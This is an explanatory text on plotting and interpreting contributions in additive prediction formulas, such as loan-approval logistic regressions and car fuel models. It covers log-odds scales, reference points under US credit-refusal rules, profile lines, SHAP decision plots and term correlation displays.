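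ExplainD, which Brett Poulin and colleagues introduced in 2006, is an earlier framework for classifiers that add up evidence. It draws the evidence from each input as a bar from a common baseline, with evidence for and against the decision on opposite sides. This makes the bars easy to compare, but they don't show the running sum. ExplainD also lets users change an input and see how the prediction changes. Rousseeuw's software similarly lets users enter the values of an imaginary case and plot it.

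### Why the steps should be in log-odds

Steps of a staircase drawn in percentage points are easier to understand than steps drawn in log-odds, but their lengths depend on their order, even though the formula has no interactions. This is because the same change in log-odds shifts the probability by more percentage points at some starting levels than at others, as in Braund's case.

Case 1's age term adds 0.673 to the linear prediction, but its effect on the probability depends on when it is added. If age comes first, it raises the total linear prediction from 0.960 to 1.633 and the probability from 72.3% to 83.7%, a gain of about 11 percentage points. If age comes last, it raises the total from 1.919 to 2.593 and the probability from 87.2% to 93.0%, a gain of about 6 points. The second gain is smaller because her other terms have already brought the probability closer to 100%, where the curve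 is flatter.

The problem affects every input. The table converts case 1's seven steps into percentage points, first in the order of the axes and then in reverse.

| Input | Term (log-odds) | Points, left to right | Points, right to left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | +0.376 | +6.9 | +2.9 |
| Duration | +0.466 | +6.7 | +5.0 |
| Instalment rate | −0.251 | −3.3 | −2.9 |
| Amount | +0.196 | +2.7 | +2.2 |
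| Age | +0.673 | +6.7 | +10.3 |
| Sex | +0.141 | +1.0 | +2.7 |
| Dependants | +0.030 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

If the steps are in percentage points, the main reason for her high prediction depends on the order of the steps. Purpose appears most important going from left to right, narrowly ahead of age and duration, but age appears more than three times as important as purpose going from right to left. In log-odds, the age term is 1.8 times the purpose term regardless of the order.

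The scale also matters because the probabilities depend on how common bad loans are in the data. According to the repository, its sample heavily overrepresents them. In a logistic regression, this overrepresentation mostly lowers the constant and leaves the coefficients about the same. If only 5% of the bank's actual loans had failed, instead of the 30% in the sample, correcting for the difference would add about 2.10 to every total linear prediction. Case 2's probability would rise from 48% to 88%, and the gain from adding case 1's age last would shrink from six percentage points to less than one.

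A good compromise is to draw the steps in log-odds and label only the start and the end with probabilities. A writer can explain a single step in words by using odds. Adding 0.673 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by 1.96, so the formula gives a 67-year-old nearly twice the odds of success of an otherwise identical applicant of average age. This ratio doesn't depend on the order of the steps or the values of the other inputs.

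### Choosing the reference point

All the terms so far compare a case with the average. But someone who asks why a prediction is low may be comparing it with something else, such as the prediction for a neighbour who got the loan.

When contributions are measured against a reference case, each input's contribution is its prediction term for the case being explained minus its prediction term for the reference case. The starting constant changes from the centercept to the reference case's total linear prediction, so the final prediction stays the same.

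Changing the reference point subtracts the same amount from an input's term in every case. This shifts the term's distribution without stretching it, so the spreads and the correlations between terms do not change. The ranking of inputs in the plot of the whole dataset therefore stays the same, but the explanation of a single case can change. The table shows case 2 measured against the average and against case 1.

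| Input | Case 2 against the average | Case 2 against case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | −0.847 | −1.313 |
| Sex | −0.315 | −0.456 |
| Age | −0.290 | −0.963 |
| Amount | −0.250 | −0.447 |
| Dependants | +0.030 | 0 |
| Instalment rate | +0.238 | +0.488 |
| Purpose | +0.376 | 0 |
| Sum | −1.058 | −2.691 |
| Starting constant | 0.960 | 2.593 |
| Total linear prediction | −0.098 | −0.098 |

Duration is the largest negative reason in both columns. Sex comes second against the average (−0.315), while age comes second against case 1 (−0.963) and is more than twice as large as sex, because the two applicants are 45 years apart. The loan's purpose was the applicant's strongest advantage over the average, but that advantage disappears in the comparison with case 1, who wanted to buy the same kind of thing.

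Both columns are correct. The left one explains why his prediction is lower than average, and the right one explains why it is lower than hers. A list of reasons is incomplete without its reference point, and whoever chooses the reference point has some influence over the list. A bank that wanted to give only two reasons without mentioning sex could do so by choosing a suitable applicant for comparison.

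The average can be an awkward reference for categories such as sex, because no applicant has an average sex and a man's term depends on the share of women in the data. The formula puts men 0.456 below women. In the data, 31% of applicants are recorded as men, so a man is 0.315 below the average. If 90% were men, the same formula would put him only 0.046 below the average and sex would drop out of his main reasons, although his disadvantage compared with a woman would still be 0.456. Comparing the two groups with each other, rather than with the average, shows whether a formula treats them differently.

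### Reasons for refusing a loan

The choice of reference point has practical consequences under American law. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Lenders must give refused applicants the specific reasons for the refusal or tell them that they have a right to receive those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the regulation, explains how to choose the reasons in its official commentary on section 1002.9(b)(2), part of *Comment for 1002.9*.

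For lenders that use a credit score, the commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both look for the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average, but one averages over all applicants and the other only over those whose total score was at or slightly above the minimum for approval. The CFPB doesn't require either method, and accepts any other that produces substantially similar results.

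Centred prediction terms provide almost exactly this comparison with all applicants. For case 2, it would give duration, sex, age and amount, in that order. However, Rousseeuw's averages come from a sample of actual loans with too many bad ones, not from everyone who applied. A lender would have to compute the averages from its own applicants, which the CFPB allows it to do while developing or using the score.

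A refused applicant probably wants to know what separated him from people who got a loan, and comparing him with applicants who barely passed comes closer to answering that. This comparison can disagree with a comparison against all applicants. Suppose that a refused applicant has contributions of −0.30 for purpose and −0.28 for age, and that people who barely passed average −0.20 for purpose and −0.05 for age. Purpose is the stronger reason when he is compared with all applicants, but age is stronger when he is compared with those who barely passed, because the gap is 0.23 for age and only 0.10 for purpose. The purpose gap is small because most people near the threshold also have unfavourable purposes.

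The two methods would probably agree on case 2. If the bank required a predicted probability of 60%, applicants who barely pass would have average contributions of about −0.16 for duration and between −0.03 and −0.08 for sex, age and amount. These are rough estimates from the published spreads and correlations. Subtracting them leaves his four reasons in the same order.

Several other rules in the commentary affect what a lender could take from a plot:

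- The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored. A letter that gave "interest rate" as a reason would fail if the input was really the share of income that goes to instalments.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to be helpful.
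- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that it was too short.

Under the last rule, a legally sufficient letter can contain much less information than a staircase. The applicant in case 2 might learn that the duration of the loan counted against him, but not whether it was too long or too short, or that it mattered more than twice as much as any other negative reason.

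This part of the commentary still stands, despite recent changes to the regulation. In April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect in July. The rule removes liability for neutral practices that have unequal effects on protected groups, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but it leaves the commentary on section 1002.9 unchanged. Two organisations sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, but the three changes they challenge, as Rouzer (2026) describes them in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, don't concern the reasons for refusals. The agency also withdrew a 2022 circular about giving reasons when a lender uses complex algorithms, listed in the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* with the date 12 May 2025, but this did not change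 the commentary.

An American lender could not use Rousseeuw's formula in any case, because sex is one of its inputs. In the commentary that accompanies the 2026 rule, the CFPB allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age but no other protected characteristic, and only if age doesn't count against elderly applicants. Deleting sex from the list of reasons would still leave it in the formula, so the lender would have to fit a new formula without it, and the other coefficients would probably change.

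### Changing the application

A plot with labelled axes also shows an applicant how other answers would have changed the prediction. Rousseeuw imagines that case 2 sees his staircase and applies again. He says that the loan is for a used car, the purpose with the highest position on its axis. He asks for 36 months instead of 48, and has his 55-year-old mother fill in the form. These changes raise the predicted probability from 48% to 89%.

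| Change | Effect on the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Television to used car | +0.652 |
| 48 to 36 months | +0.375 |
| Age 22 to 55 | +0.706 |
| Male to female | +0.456 |
| 5,951 to 6,000 marks | −0.005 |
| Total | +2.185 |

Putting the mother's name on the form accounts for more than half of the gain. It would raise the probability to 74% without any change to the loan or its purpose.

Rousseeuw warns that publishing the whole prediction formula could help people game the system. A fully labelled staircase comes close to publishing it. Two labels on the duration axis are enough to work out that each additional month lowers the log-odds by 0.031, and the probabilities on the rightmost axis give the constant. By measuring the plot, an applicant could reconstruct the formula and calculate the result of any application.

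A bank could reduce this risk by showing the applicant's own terms without the labels for other values. He would learn that duration lowered his score by 0.847, but not how much a shorter loan would help. Honest applicants would also learn less, however. A bank can also disclose an applicant's data without disclosing the formula. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that a Colorado law taking effect on 1 January 2027 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and to let them correct errors. A customer could then discover that the bank had recorded the wrong age, without seeing how many points each year was worth.

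The 89% is the formula's prediction for an application with these values. It does not mean that the changes would make this man more likely to repay. The formula summarizes a pattern among past borrowers, in which people who bought used cars repaid more often than others with the same recorded duration, amount, age and so on. They may have had steadier jobs or higher incomes, neither of which is in the formula. If the man writes "used car" and buys a television, his predicted probability rises, but his ability to repay stays the same. If many applicants did this, the stated purpose of a loan would become a worse predictor of repayment.

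Even an honest change may not have the effect the formula predicts. Repaying 5,951 marks over 48 months costs about 124 marks a month before interest, and repaying 6,000 marks over 36 months costs about 167. The instalments would take up a third more of the same income, which could make repayment harder. They could also change the instalment rate, one of the seven inputs, which the altered application leaves at 2. One step on that input is worth 0.244, about two thirds of the 0.375 gained from the shorter duration. Reading one axis while holding the others fixed can describe a loan that this applicant could never get. To find out whether a shorter loan would help people like him repay, a bank would need evidence from changing the duration itself, for instance by offering randomly chosen durations to similar applicants.

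## Comparing cases with profile lines

The *profile line* is a faint grey broken line that joins a single case's marks across the axes of a predictions plot. Rousseeuw offers it as an option to make plots of different cases easier to compare. It works only with marked distributions, not with staircases, because the axes of a staircase are shifted.

Rousseeuw places the predictions plot in the family of *parallel coordinate plots*, in which each variable has its own axis and each case is a line across all of them. As early as 1833, the French lawyer André-Michel Guerry ranked crimes by age group along parallel axes and connected the positions of each crime.

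Most parallel coordinate plots show raw inputs. For the car data, one axis would be in kilograms and another in seconds, and somebody would have to choose a scale for each. In a predictions plot, all the axes share one scale, and height shows a feature's contribution to the prediction. A car that takes 4.4 seconds to reach 62 mph would be near the bottom of an axis in seconds, but it is near the top of the acceleration axis in a predictions plot because the formula predicts higher fuel use for quick cars.

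### A Bentley and a Kia

The fuel formula predicts 0.0455 gallons per mile for a Bentley Continental and 0.0063 for a Kia Rio, a gap of 0.0392. The table shows the terms that Rousseeuw prints for the two cars, converted to gallons per thousand miles. Some sums are off by 0.01 because of rounding.

| Input | Bentley | Kia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +8.57 | −4.20 | 12.77 |
| Acceleration | +6.21 | −8.84 | 15.05 |
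| Fuel type | +3.22 | −5.20 | 8.42 |
| Driven wheels | +1.52 | −1.41 | 2.93 |
| Sum of terms | +19.52 | −19.66 | 39.18 |
| Centercept | 25.99 | 25.99 | 0 |
| Total prediction | 45.51 | 6.33 | 39.18 |

The Bentley's profile line is above zero on every axis, and the Kia's is below zero on every axis. The vertical distance between the lines on an axis shows how much that input contributes to the gap between the two predictions. Acceleration accounts for 38% of the gap and weight for 33%.

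Neither car's own plot would show this ranking. Weight is the Bentley's largest term, so it is the main reason the formula predicts higher fuel use for the Bentley than for the average car, but acceleration is the main reason the Bentley's prediction is higher than the Kia's.

The average car has no influence on the last column. For a numerical input j and two cars A and B, the difference between the terms is

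b_j × (x_Aj − mean of x_j) − b_j × (x_Bj − mean of x_j) = b_j × (x_Aj − x_Bj)

Subtracting one car's contribution from the other's cancels the mean, as it would any other reference point, and subtracting the totals cancels the centercept. A reader can therefore check the differences using only the coefficients and the two cars' specifications. The website of the British television programme *Top Gear*, which supplied the data, lists the Bentley Continental GT 6.0 W12 2dr Auto at 2,320 kg and the Kia Rio 1.1 CRDi 2 EcoDynamics 5dr at 1,191 kg. The Bentley is 1,129 kg heavier, and the formula adds 0.01131 gallons per thousand miles for each kilogram, which gives a difference of 12.77 gallons per thousand miles.

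Rousseeuw's published plots of the two cars are hard to compare because he draws the Bentley as a marked distribution and the Kia as a staircase. Anyone who wants to compare their profile lines has to redraw the Kia plot.

### Ordinary lines and wrong predictions

The Kia's profile line, like its staircase, does not show that the predicted 158 miles per gallon is implausible. The fuel figures in the dataset combine urban and extra-urban driving, according to robustHD's *Top Gear car data*. Wheel World Reviews' *Road test* gives an official combined figure of 74.3 miles per gallon for the three-door version of this Kia, less than half the prediction. Drivers reported only about 59, according to Powell's *What is the real mpg for a Kia Rio?* (2022).

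At 74.3 miles per gallon, the Kia would use 13.5 gallons per thousand miles, so the prediction is 7.1 gallons too low. This is an ordinary error for the formula, whose residual standard error (roughly the typical size of its errors) is 8.0. It looks large in miles per gallon because the Kia uses so little fuel. Adding 7.1 to the Bentley's prediction would only change it from 22 to 19 miles per gallon. The formula can also predict negative fuel consumption, as it would for a car like the Kia that was 300 kg lighter and took 2.5 seconds longer to reach 62 mph.

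A car with an even more ordinary profile line can have a much larger prediction error. RobPy's *TopGear Data* lists the BMW i3 at 470 miles per gallon because it is an electric car with a small backup petrol engine, and the official test gave it credit for the miles it drove on its battery. The formula treats it as a petrol car with rear-wheel drive and predicts 34 miles per gallon, the largest overprediction of fuel use for any car in the fit. Yet all four of the i3's terms are within one spread of zero, so its profile line would look like a typical car's. The error would be obvious in a plot of the prediction errors.

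### Profile lines and running totals

The SHAP package's *decision plot* also draws a line for each case, but the line shows the running total of the contributions, not each one separately. As SHAP's documentation explains, each input has a row. Each line starts at the average prediction at the bottom, moves left or right by each input's contribution, and reaches its case's prediction at the top. A decision plot is essentially a staircase turned on its side, with many cases and no distributions.

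By default, the most important input is at the top and therefore comes last. For the two cars, a decision plot would show these running totals, in gallons per thousand miles:

| After adding | Bentley | Kia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.99 | 25.99 | 0 |
| Driven wheels | 27.51 | 24.58 | 2.93 |
| Fuel type | 30.73 | 19.38 | 11.35 |
| Weight | 39.30 | 15.18 | 24.12 |
| Acceleration | 45.51 | 6.33 | 39.18 |

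The gap of 24.12 after adding weight includes the effects of driven wheels and fuel type. To find the effect of weight alone, a reader has to subtract the previous gap of 11.35. Profile lines show the effect of weight directly, but they don't show how the differences build up to the final gap.

Crossings also mean different things for profile lines and running totals. The profile lines of the two loan applicants, the 67-year-old woman and the 22-year-old man, cross twice because his term is higher than hers for the instalment rate but lower for the inputs on either side, duration and amount. Their running totals never cross, because duration puts her ahead by 1.313 and the instalment rate reduces her lead by only 0.488. Profile lines therefore make it easier to find the inputs on which the weaker applicant did better.

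### Outliers, similar reasons and what-if series

SHAP demonstrates decision plots with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One plot shows everyone with a predicted probability between 3% and 10%. Their lines all end close together, so any large differences must be in the paths. Two lines clearly diverge from the rest, mainly because of age, capital losses and capital gains. An extreme contribution is easy to spot in a decision plot because it shifts the line until other contributions offset it. A profile line returns to normal on the next axis, but the grey distribution behind it shows how rare the extreme value is. SHAP recommends looking for outliers in log-odds rather than probabilities.

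Profile lines can also separate cases that have similar predictions for different reasons. Among people with a predicted probability of at least 98%, SHAP shows one group of paths dominated by capital gains and another dominated by capital losses. Similarly, the car formula predicts the same fuel consumption for a 1,200 kg petrol car and a 1,945 kg diesel if they match on acceleration and driven wheels. Their profile lines cross between weight and fuel type because the petrol car's lower weight offsets the higher consumption associated with its fuel.

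For a *what-if series*, an analyst copies one case many times and changes a single input. SHAP takes a 56-year-old married man with no capital gains and varies his gains from $0 to $10,000 in steps of $100. Few predictions fall between 20% and 80%. Most are low below about $4,300 and high above it, but the predictions at $0, $3,000 and $3,100 are unexpectedly high, and the one at $5,000 is unexpectedly low. These exceptions give an analyst good reason to distrust how the model treats capital gains. SHAP warns that the results apply only to this man's record.

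A what-if series is much less informative for a formula with one term per input. The profile lines would differ on only one axis, and the running totals would be parallel after the changed input. The labels on a single axis of the predictions plot already show the same information.

Changing one input may change others, as when a shorter loan raises the monthly instalments. *XplainAct* (Zhang, Hegde and Mueller, 2025) addresses this problem with a parallel coordinate plot of raw inputs for American counties. When a user changes one input, the software also adjusts the inputs that depend on it and draws a new line beside the original. An expert or an algorithm must supply the causal model used for these adjustments, so the new line is only as trustworthy as that model.

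### Too many lines and the order of the axes

According to SHAP, a decision plot with too many predictions becomes unintelligible, and profile lines have the same problem. The lines for 251 cars form 31,375 pairs, and each pair could cross once between every two neighbouring axes. Categorical inputs make it worse. The lines for about 155 petrol cars would meet at a single point on the fuel-type axis, and readers couldn't tell which line was which on the other side.

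*A grammar of graphics framework for generalized parallel coordinate plots* (2020) recommends controlling which lines lie on top, for example by drawing small groups over large ones. Drawing fewer lines is simpler. Zhang and colleagues have data on more than 3,000 counties but show only the selected county and its ten nearest neighbours. In a predictions plot, the grey distributions already represent the whole dataset, so it makes sense to add lines only for the two or three cases being compared.

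The order of the axes also affects what a reader sees. *Parallel Coordinate Order for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) points out that the lines show relationships between neighbouring axes but not between distant ones. The seven inputs of the loan formula form 21 pairs, and any order puts only six of these pairs on neighbouring axes. *StorySets* (2025) lists methods that choose an order based on correlations, clusters or outliers, so the best order depends on what the reader is looking for.

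The slope of a profile line between two axes has no meaning in itself. The axes are ordered from the largest spread to the smallest, so lines generally tend towards zero on the right, as the Bentley's does in falling steadily from +8.57 to +1.52. A different order would make the Bentley's line zigzag, and moving the axes closer together would make every slope steeper. The number of crossings also depends on the order. If the instalment rate were the last axis, the two applicants' lines would cross once instead of twice.

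In a decision plot, by contrast, the line's sideways movement within a row is that input's contribution. The line's overall shape still depends on the order of the inputs, which SHAP by default ranks by their importance for the cases in the plot, so the same person's line can change shape when an analyst plots it alone. An analyst comparing two decision plots should give them the same order and scale, which SHAP can save from one plot and apply to the next.

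### Clustering cases by their contributions

When there are too many lines to draw, a clustering algorithm can group cases with similar contributions. Unlike raw inputs, contributions don't need to be rescaled first, and inputs that barely affect the prediction have little influence on the clusters.

Lin and Fukuyama (2025), in *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, test this on 1,500 simulated cases with ten inputs and three classes. Cases typically belong to the last class when the first two inputs have opposite signs, so there are two routes into that class, depending on which input is positive. A two-dimensional map of the raw data shows no groups, but clustering the Shapley values produces four clusters, including one for each route. The model classified 90% of new cases correctly, so it had learned the pattern well. Clusters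 from a worse model could reflect its mistakes instead.

The number of clusters depends partly on the chosen settings. With finer settings, one of the four clusters splits in two because of an input with a minor effect. Lin and Fukuyama see this as a sign of stability, since the main groups remain. The split also means that an analyst who reports a number of "types" of cases should say how that number changes with the settings.

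Their other example uses data on 2,422 people who were cognitively normal or had mild cognitive impairment, Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. Two of the clusters consist mainly of Alzheimer's patients. The average predictions for these two clusters are almost identical, but for different reasons. The table shows the average contributions of two tests to the prediction of Alzheimer's.

| Test | Cluster 2 | Cluster 5 |
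|---|---|---|
| Clinical Dementia Rating (interviews with patient and care partner) | 1.91 | 0.57 |
| Mini Mental State Examination | 0.22 | 1.21 |

Lin and Fukuyama suggest that the best treatment may differ between these groups. The clusters alone are weak evidence for that, because both tests measure cognitive problems and two patients with the same disease could do badly on different tests. To support the suggestion, researchers would have to show that the groups differ in something outside the model, such as how the disease progresses or how patients respond to a drug.

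### More than two classes

When there are more than two classes, it matters how much an input contributes to each one. For example, the Clinical Dementia Rating's average contributions in two clusters made up mostly of people with mild impairment are as follows.

| Predicted class | Cluster 3 | Cluster 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitively normal | −0.52 | −4.31 |
| Mild cognitive impairment | +0.92 | +1.19 |
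| Alzheimer's or dementia | −1.50 | −0.50 |

The contributions to mild impairment are similar in clusters 3 and 6, but the rating mainly counts against Alzheimer's in cluster 3 and against being normal in cluster 6. A plot of the contributions to mild impairment alone would not show this difference.

SHAP's decision plot can show one case with a separate line for each class. Its example uses a model with five classes, from no heart disease to advanced disease. For one patient, the model's output strongly indicates disease but doesn't clearly separate the three most severe classes. The classes have different average predictions. To make the lines easier to compare, SHAP starts them all at the mean of these averages instead of at each class's own average, then adjusts the contributions so that each line ends at its class's prediction.

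Lin and Fukuyama's multi-class waterfall path instead shows all the classes in a single line per case or cluster. To fit it onto a page, they either keep only two classes or use *principal component analysis*, which finds the two directions that preserve the most variation. Keeping two classes gives each axis a clear meaning and lets a reader measure the steps, but it leaves out the other classes. Principal components retain information about all the classes, but each axis mixes them.

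In their 2026 comparison of classifiers, Lin and Fukuyama draw one of these paths for each cluster by averaging the contributions within it. This avoids having too many lines but hides the variation within each cluster. If an input raises the prediction for half of a cluster and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, its segment in the average path has zero length.

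## Showing which terms move together

Profile lines show whether two terms rise and fall together in a handful of cases. To show this for a whole dataset, Rousseeuw designed the *term correlation display*, a grid of coloured cells with one row and one column for each term. It shows which pairs of terms increase the spread of the total and which reduce it, including pairs of large terms that mostly cancel out.

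### Building the display

Analysts often draw such grids for the correlations between inputs, which leaves out categorical inputs. A car's driven wheels, for example, have no numerical value to correlate with its weight. But the term for driven wheels is a number for every car, so it can be included in a grid of terms. In the fuel formula, it has a correlation of 0.62 with the weight term and 0.65 with the acceleration term. Cars with four-wheel or rear-wheel drive tend to be heavy and quick, and the formula predicts higher fuel use for all three traits.

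Red cells mark positive correlations and blue cells negative ones. The colour fades to white as the correlation approaches zero.

For two numerical inputs, the terms have the same correlation as the inputs, except that the sign may change:

correlation of f_j and f_k = (sign of b_j × b_k) × correlation of x_j and x_k

A negative slope turns an input's high values into low terms, so if only one of two inputs has a negative slope, the correlation between their terms has the opposite sign from the correlation between the inputs. In the fuel data, heavier cars tend to have shorter acceleration times, with a correlation of −0.49. The slope is positive for weight and negative for acceleration time, so the terms have a correlation of +0.49. In the loan formula, duration and amount both have negative slopes, so the terms have the same correlation as the inputs, 0.62. For an input with three or more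 categories, the correlation also depends on the sizes of the coefficients, so another formula for the same cars could give a different correlation for driven wheels.

Rousseeuw also varies the sizes of the cells, which he had not seen in any earlier correlation plot. The side of each square on the diagonal is proportional to the spread of its term, so its area is proportional to the term's variance. Every other cell is a rectangle whose sides match the spreads of its two terms. Its area times its correlation is proportional to the covariance, because a correlation is a covariance divided by the two spreads. The sizes can be compared only because all terms are in the same units, unlike raw inputs, which might be measured in kilograms and seconds.

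A pale rectangle can represent a stronger covariance than a darker one if it is larger. In the loan formula, the correlation is −0.27 between the amount and instalment-rate terms, and only −0.12 between the purpose and duration terms. But the purpose and duration terms have larger spreads, so their paler rectangle represents a covariance of −0.023, compared with −0.019 for the darker one. Few readers could multiply area by colour this precisely, so it helps that the software also prints the correlations. One option makes the area of each diagonal square proportional to the term's spread instead of its variance. This keeps small terms visible, but area times correlation no longer equals the covariance.

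### Where the variance of the total comes from

Measured from the centercept, the total is the sum of the centred terms: f = f_1 + f_2 + … + f_p. Squaring this sum gives the square of each term plus twice the product of each pair. All the terms average zero, so averaging over the cases turns the squares into variances and the products into covariances:

variance of f = Σ s_j² + 2 Σ r_jk s_j s_k

Here s_j is the spread of term j, r_jk is the correlation between terms j and k, and the second sum runs over all pairs. Each pair fills two cells of the grid, one on each side of the diagonal. Multiplying each cell's area by its correlation and adding up the results over the whole grid therefore gives the variance of the total.

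The table applies this to the horsepower formula, using the spreads and correlations Rousseeuw reports. The total differs slightly from the square of 149.2 because the correlations are rounded.

| Source of variance | Squared horsepower | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement alone | 8,425 | 38% |
| Top speed alone | 4,676 | 21% |
| Length alone | 34 | 0.2% |
| Displacement with top speed | 10,043 | 45% |
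| Displacement with length | −598 | −3% |
| Top speed with length | −358 | −2% |
| Total | 22,222 | 100% |

The largest share of the variance, 45%, comes from displacement and top speed moving together. The formula determines how much horsepower each input contributes to each car's prediction, but not how to divide this shared variance between the two. Leaving length aside, displacement accounts for 83% of the variance if all of the shared part is assigned to it, and 38% if all of the shared part is assigned to top speed. A statement such as "engine size explains most of the differences" therefore depends on how the analyst divides the shared variance.

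### Row sums

One such rule gives each term half of the shared variance of every pair it belongs to. The result is the sum of the term's row in the grid, which is also the covariance of the term with the total:

covariance of f_j and f = s_j² + Σ r_jk s_j s_k, summed over all other terms k

The row sums of all the terms add up to the variance of the total. In the horsepower formula, the row sum for displacement is 59% of that variance, the one for top speed is 43%, and the one for length is −2%.

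Averaging over orders, as Shapley values do, gives the same split. Leaving length aside again, top speed adds 4,676 to the variance if it comes first and 14,719 if it comes after displacement. The average of the two is top speed's own variance plus half of the shared part. Both methods treat the two inputs symmetrically by design, so their agreement doesn't show that the split is a fact about cars.

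A row sum divided by the total variance is the slope of the best-fitting line for the term against the total. If one car's prediction is 100 horsepower higher than another's, its displacement term is 59 horsepower higher on this line.

The next table compares each term's own variance with its row sum for two other formulas, both as shares of the total variance.

| Formula | Term | Own variance | Row sum |
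|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel use | Weight | 21% | 31% |
| | Acceleration | 20% | 39% |
| | Fuel type | 18% | 19% |
| | Driven wheels | 2% | 11% |
| *Titanic* | Sex | 55% | 62% |
| | Class | 35% | 33% |
| | Age | 12% | 4% |
| | Siblings and spouses | 4% | 1% |
| | Parents and children | 0.1% | 1% |

The weight term has the largest spread in the fuel formula, but the acceleration term has the largest row sum because it correlates positively with all the others. The weight term correlates negatively with the fuel type term, since diesel cars tend to be heavier. The row sum for driven wheels is five times that term's own variance. Most of this sum comes from correlations with weight and acceleration, so it would be a poor guide to how much the prediction changes if only the driven wheels change.

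Age in the *Titanic* formula is the opposite case, a fairly large term with a small row sum. Such a term can strongly affect individual predictions, but other terms tend to offset it. First-class passengers were older on average, so their class raised their predictions while their age lowered them. Across all passengers, the age term correlates only about 0.10 with the total. Age still matters, because the class term no longer offsets it when comparing passengers in the same class.

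A negative row sum means that the term tends to be low where the total is high. Based on the numbers for length, a regression of horsepower on length alone would have a slope of about +170 horsepower per metre, because long cars tend to have large engines and high top speeds. The slope is −13 once the formula includes both of those inputs. Rousseeuw points out that such reversals often happen when inputs are correlated. In a least-squares fit, a numerical input with a row sum of zero is uncorrelated with the outcome. If its term is also large, the input is called a *suppressor variable*.

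### An experiment with near-duplicate inputs

To show what strongly correlated inputs do to the plots, Rousseeuw replaces two inputs of the loan formula, the duration in months and the number of dependants, with their sum and their difference:

x1 = duration + dependants

x2 = duration − dependants

Almost all borrowers have one or two dependants, while durations vary by about 12 months around their mean. Both new inputs are therefore nearly the same as the duration, and their correlation is 0.998. They still contain all the original information, since half their sum is the duration and half their difference is the number of dependants. The refitted formula makes exactly the same predictions, but its terms look very different.

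| | Duration | Dependants | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.031 | −0.195 | −0.113 | +0.082 |
| Spread of the term | 0.377 | 0.071 | 1.367 | 0.991 |
| Term for case 1 | +0.466 | +0.030 | +1.71 | −1.21 |
| Row sum, share of total variance | 28% | 0% | 102% | −74% |

The new slopes are half the sum and half the difference of the old ones. One extra dependant lowers the log-odds much more than one extra month does, but the number of dependants now affects the formula only through the small difference between x1 and x2. The new slopes must therefore be large and have opposite signs. They also multiply the duration, which varies much more than the number of dependants, so the two terms are huge and nearly cancel.

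Because the slopes have opposite signs, the correlation of 0.998 between the inputs becomes −0.998 between the terms. Together, the two terms have a spread of only 0.38:

√(1.367² + 0.991² − 2 × 0.998 × 1.367 × 0.991) ≈ 0.38

The duration and dependants terms also have a combined spread of 0.38, their combined row sum is still 28%, and case 1's two terms still add up to +0.50. The change of inputs affects every quantity computed for x1 or x2 alone but none computed for the pair.

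An explanation of case 1 would be the most misleading. The original formula shows her short loan as a moderate advantage. The new one shows a very large advantage for x1 and a very large disadvantage for x2, although both reflect the same six months. The upward arrow for x2 is just as misleading. Raising x2 while x1 stays fixed means adding months and removing the same number of dependants, but the arrow makes longer loans alone seem favourable.

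### Warning signs and remedies

The experiment produces four warning signs:

- Two terms have larger spreads (1.367 and 0.991) than the total (0.809).
- Their distributions look like mirror images, with arrows pointing in opposite directions.
- The correlation display has a large dark blue rectangle.
- The variances of the terms add up to 5.1 times the variance of the total. In the original loan formula, they add up to 1.01 times.

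These warning signs all come from terms cancelling each other, so near-duplicates whose slopes have the same sign produce none of them. If a formula divided the effect of engine size equally between two almost identical measurements of it, both terms would look moderate, and only a dark red cell would show that they move together. Without that cell, a reader might conclude that neither measurement matters much.

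The display can also fail to show cancellation among many terms, because each cell compares only two. If one term were the exact opposite of the sum of nine unrelated terms with equal spreads, its correlation with each of them would be only −0.33. The grid would look fairly pale even though the ten terms always summed to zero. Comparing the sum of the terms' variances with the variance of their total would reveal the cancellation.

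There are three main remedies.

*Combining the terms* means adding them up and drawing the result on a single axis. This doesn't change the formula or its predictions. In the experiment, it would replace two misleading axes with one that has a spread of 0.38. However, many combinations of x1 and x2 give the same height, so the axis no longer has simple labels and the reader can't tell which input was responsible.

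*Dropping an input* simplifies the formula but changes what the other terms mean. If someone removed top speed from the horsepower formula and refitted it, the spread of displacement would grow from 92 to about 146, because displacement would take over the part of the top-speed term that it can predict. The predictions would also change, typically by about 41 horsepower. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when a model that adds up effects omits a relevant input, the remaining effect absorbs whatever part of the missing effect the remaining inputs can predict. Dropping x2 from the loan formula would do much less harm, because the model would lose little more than the small effect of dependants.

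*Re-expressing the inputs* can keep the predictions the same while making the terms less correlated. Going back from x1 and x2 to duration and dependants is the ideal case. For two measurements of engine size, an analyst could use their average and their difference. The term for the difference would usually be small, unless its slope was very large. The drawbacks are that readers have to understand the new inputs and that the plot depends on which of many equivalent versions the analyst chooses.

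Combining inputs is the safest choice for a published plot if nobody needs to separate them, because it can't change any prediction. Re-expressing them is better when the new inputs mean something to the reader. Dropping an input only because its cell is dark seems hard to justify, since that changes the formula the plot should explain.

### Penalising correlated terms during training

An *additive model* replaces the straight line for each input with a curve, but still adds up one term per input. Its terms can depend on one another, which statisticians call *concurvity*, even when the inputs have no linear correlation. In the extreme case, there are curves for several inputs that always add up to zero. A model can then add any multiple of these curves to its terms without changing its predictions, so the data can't determine the separate terms.

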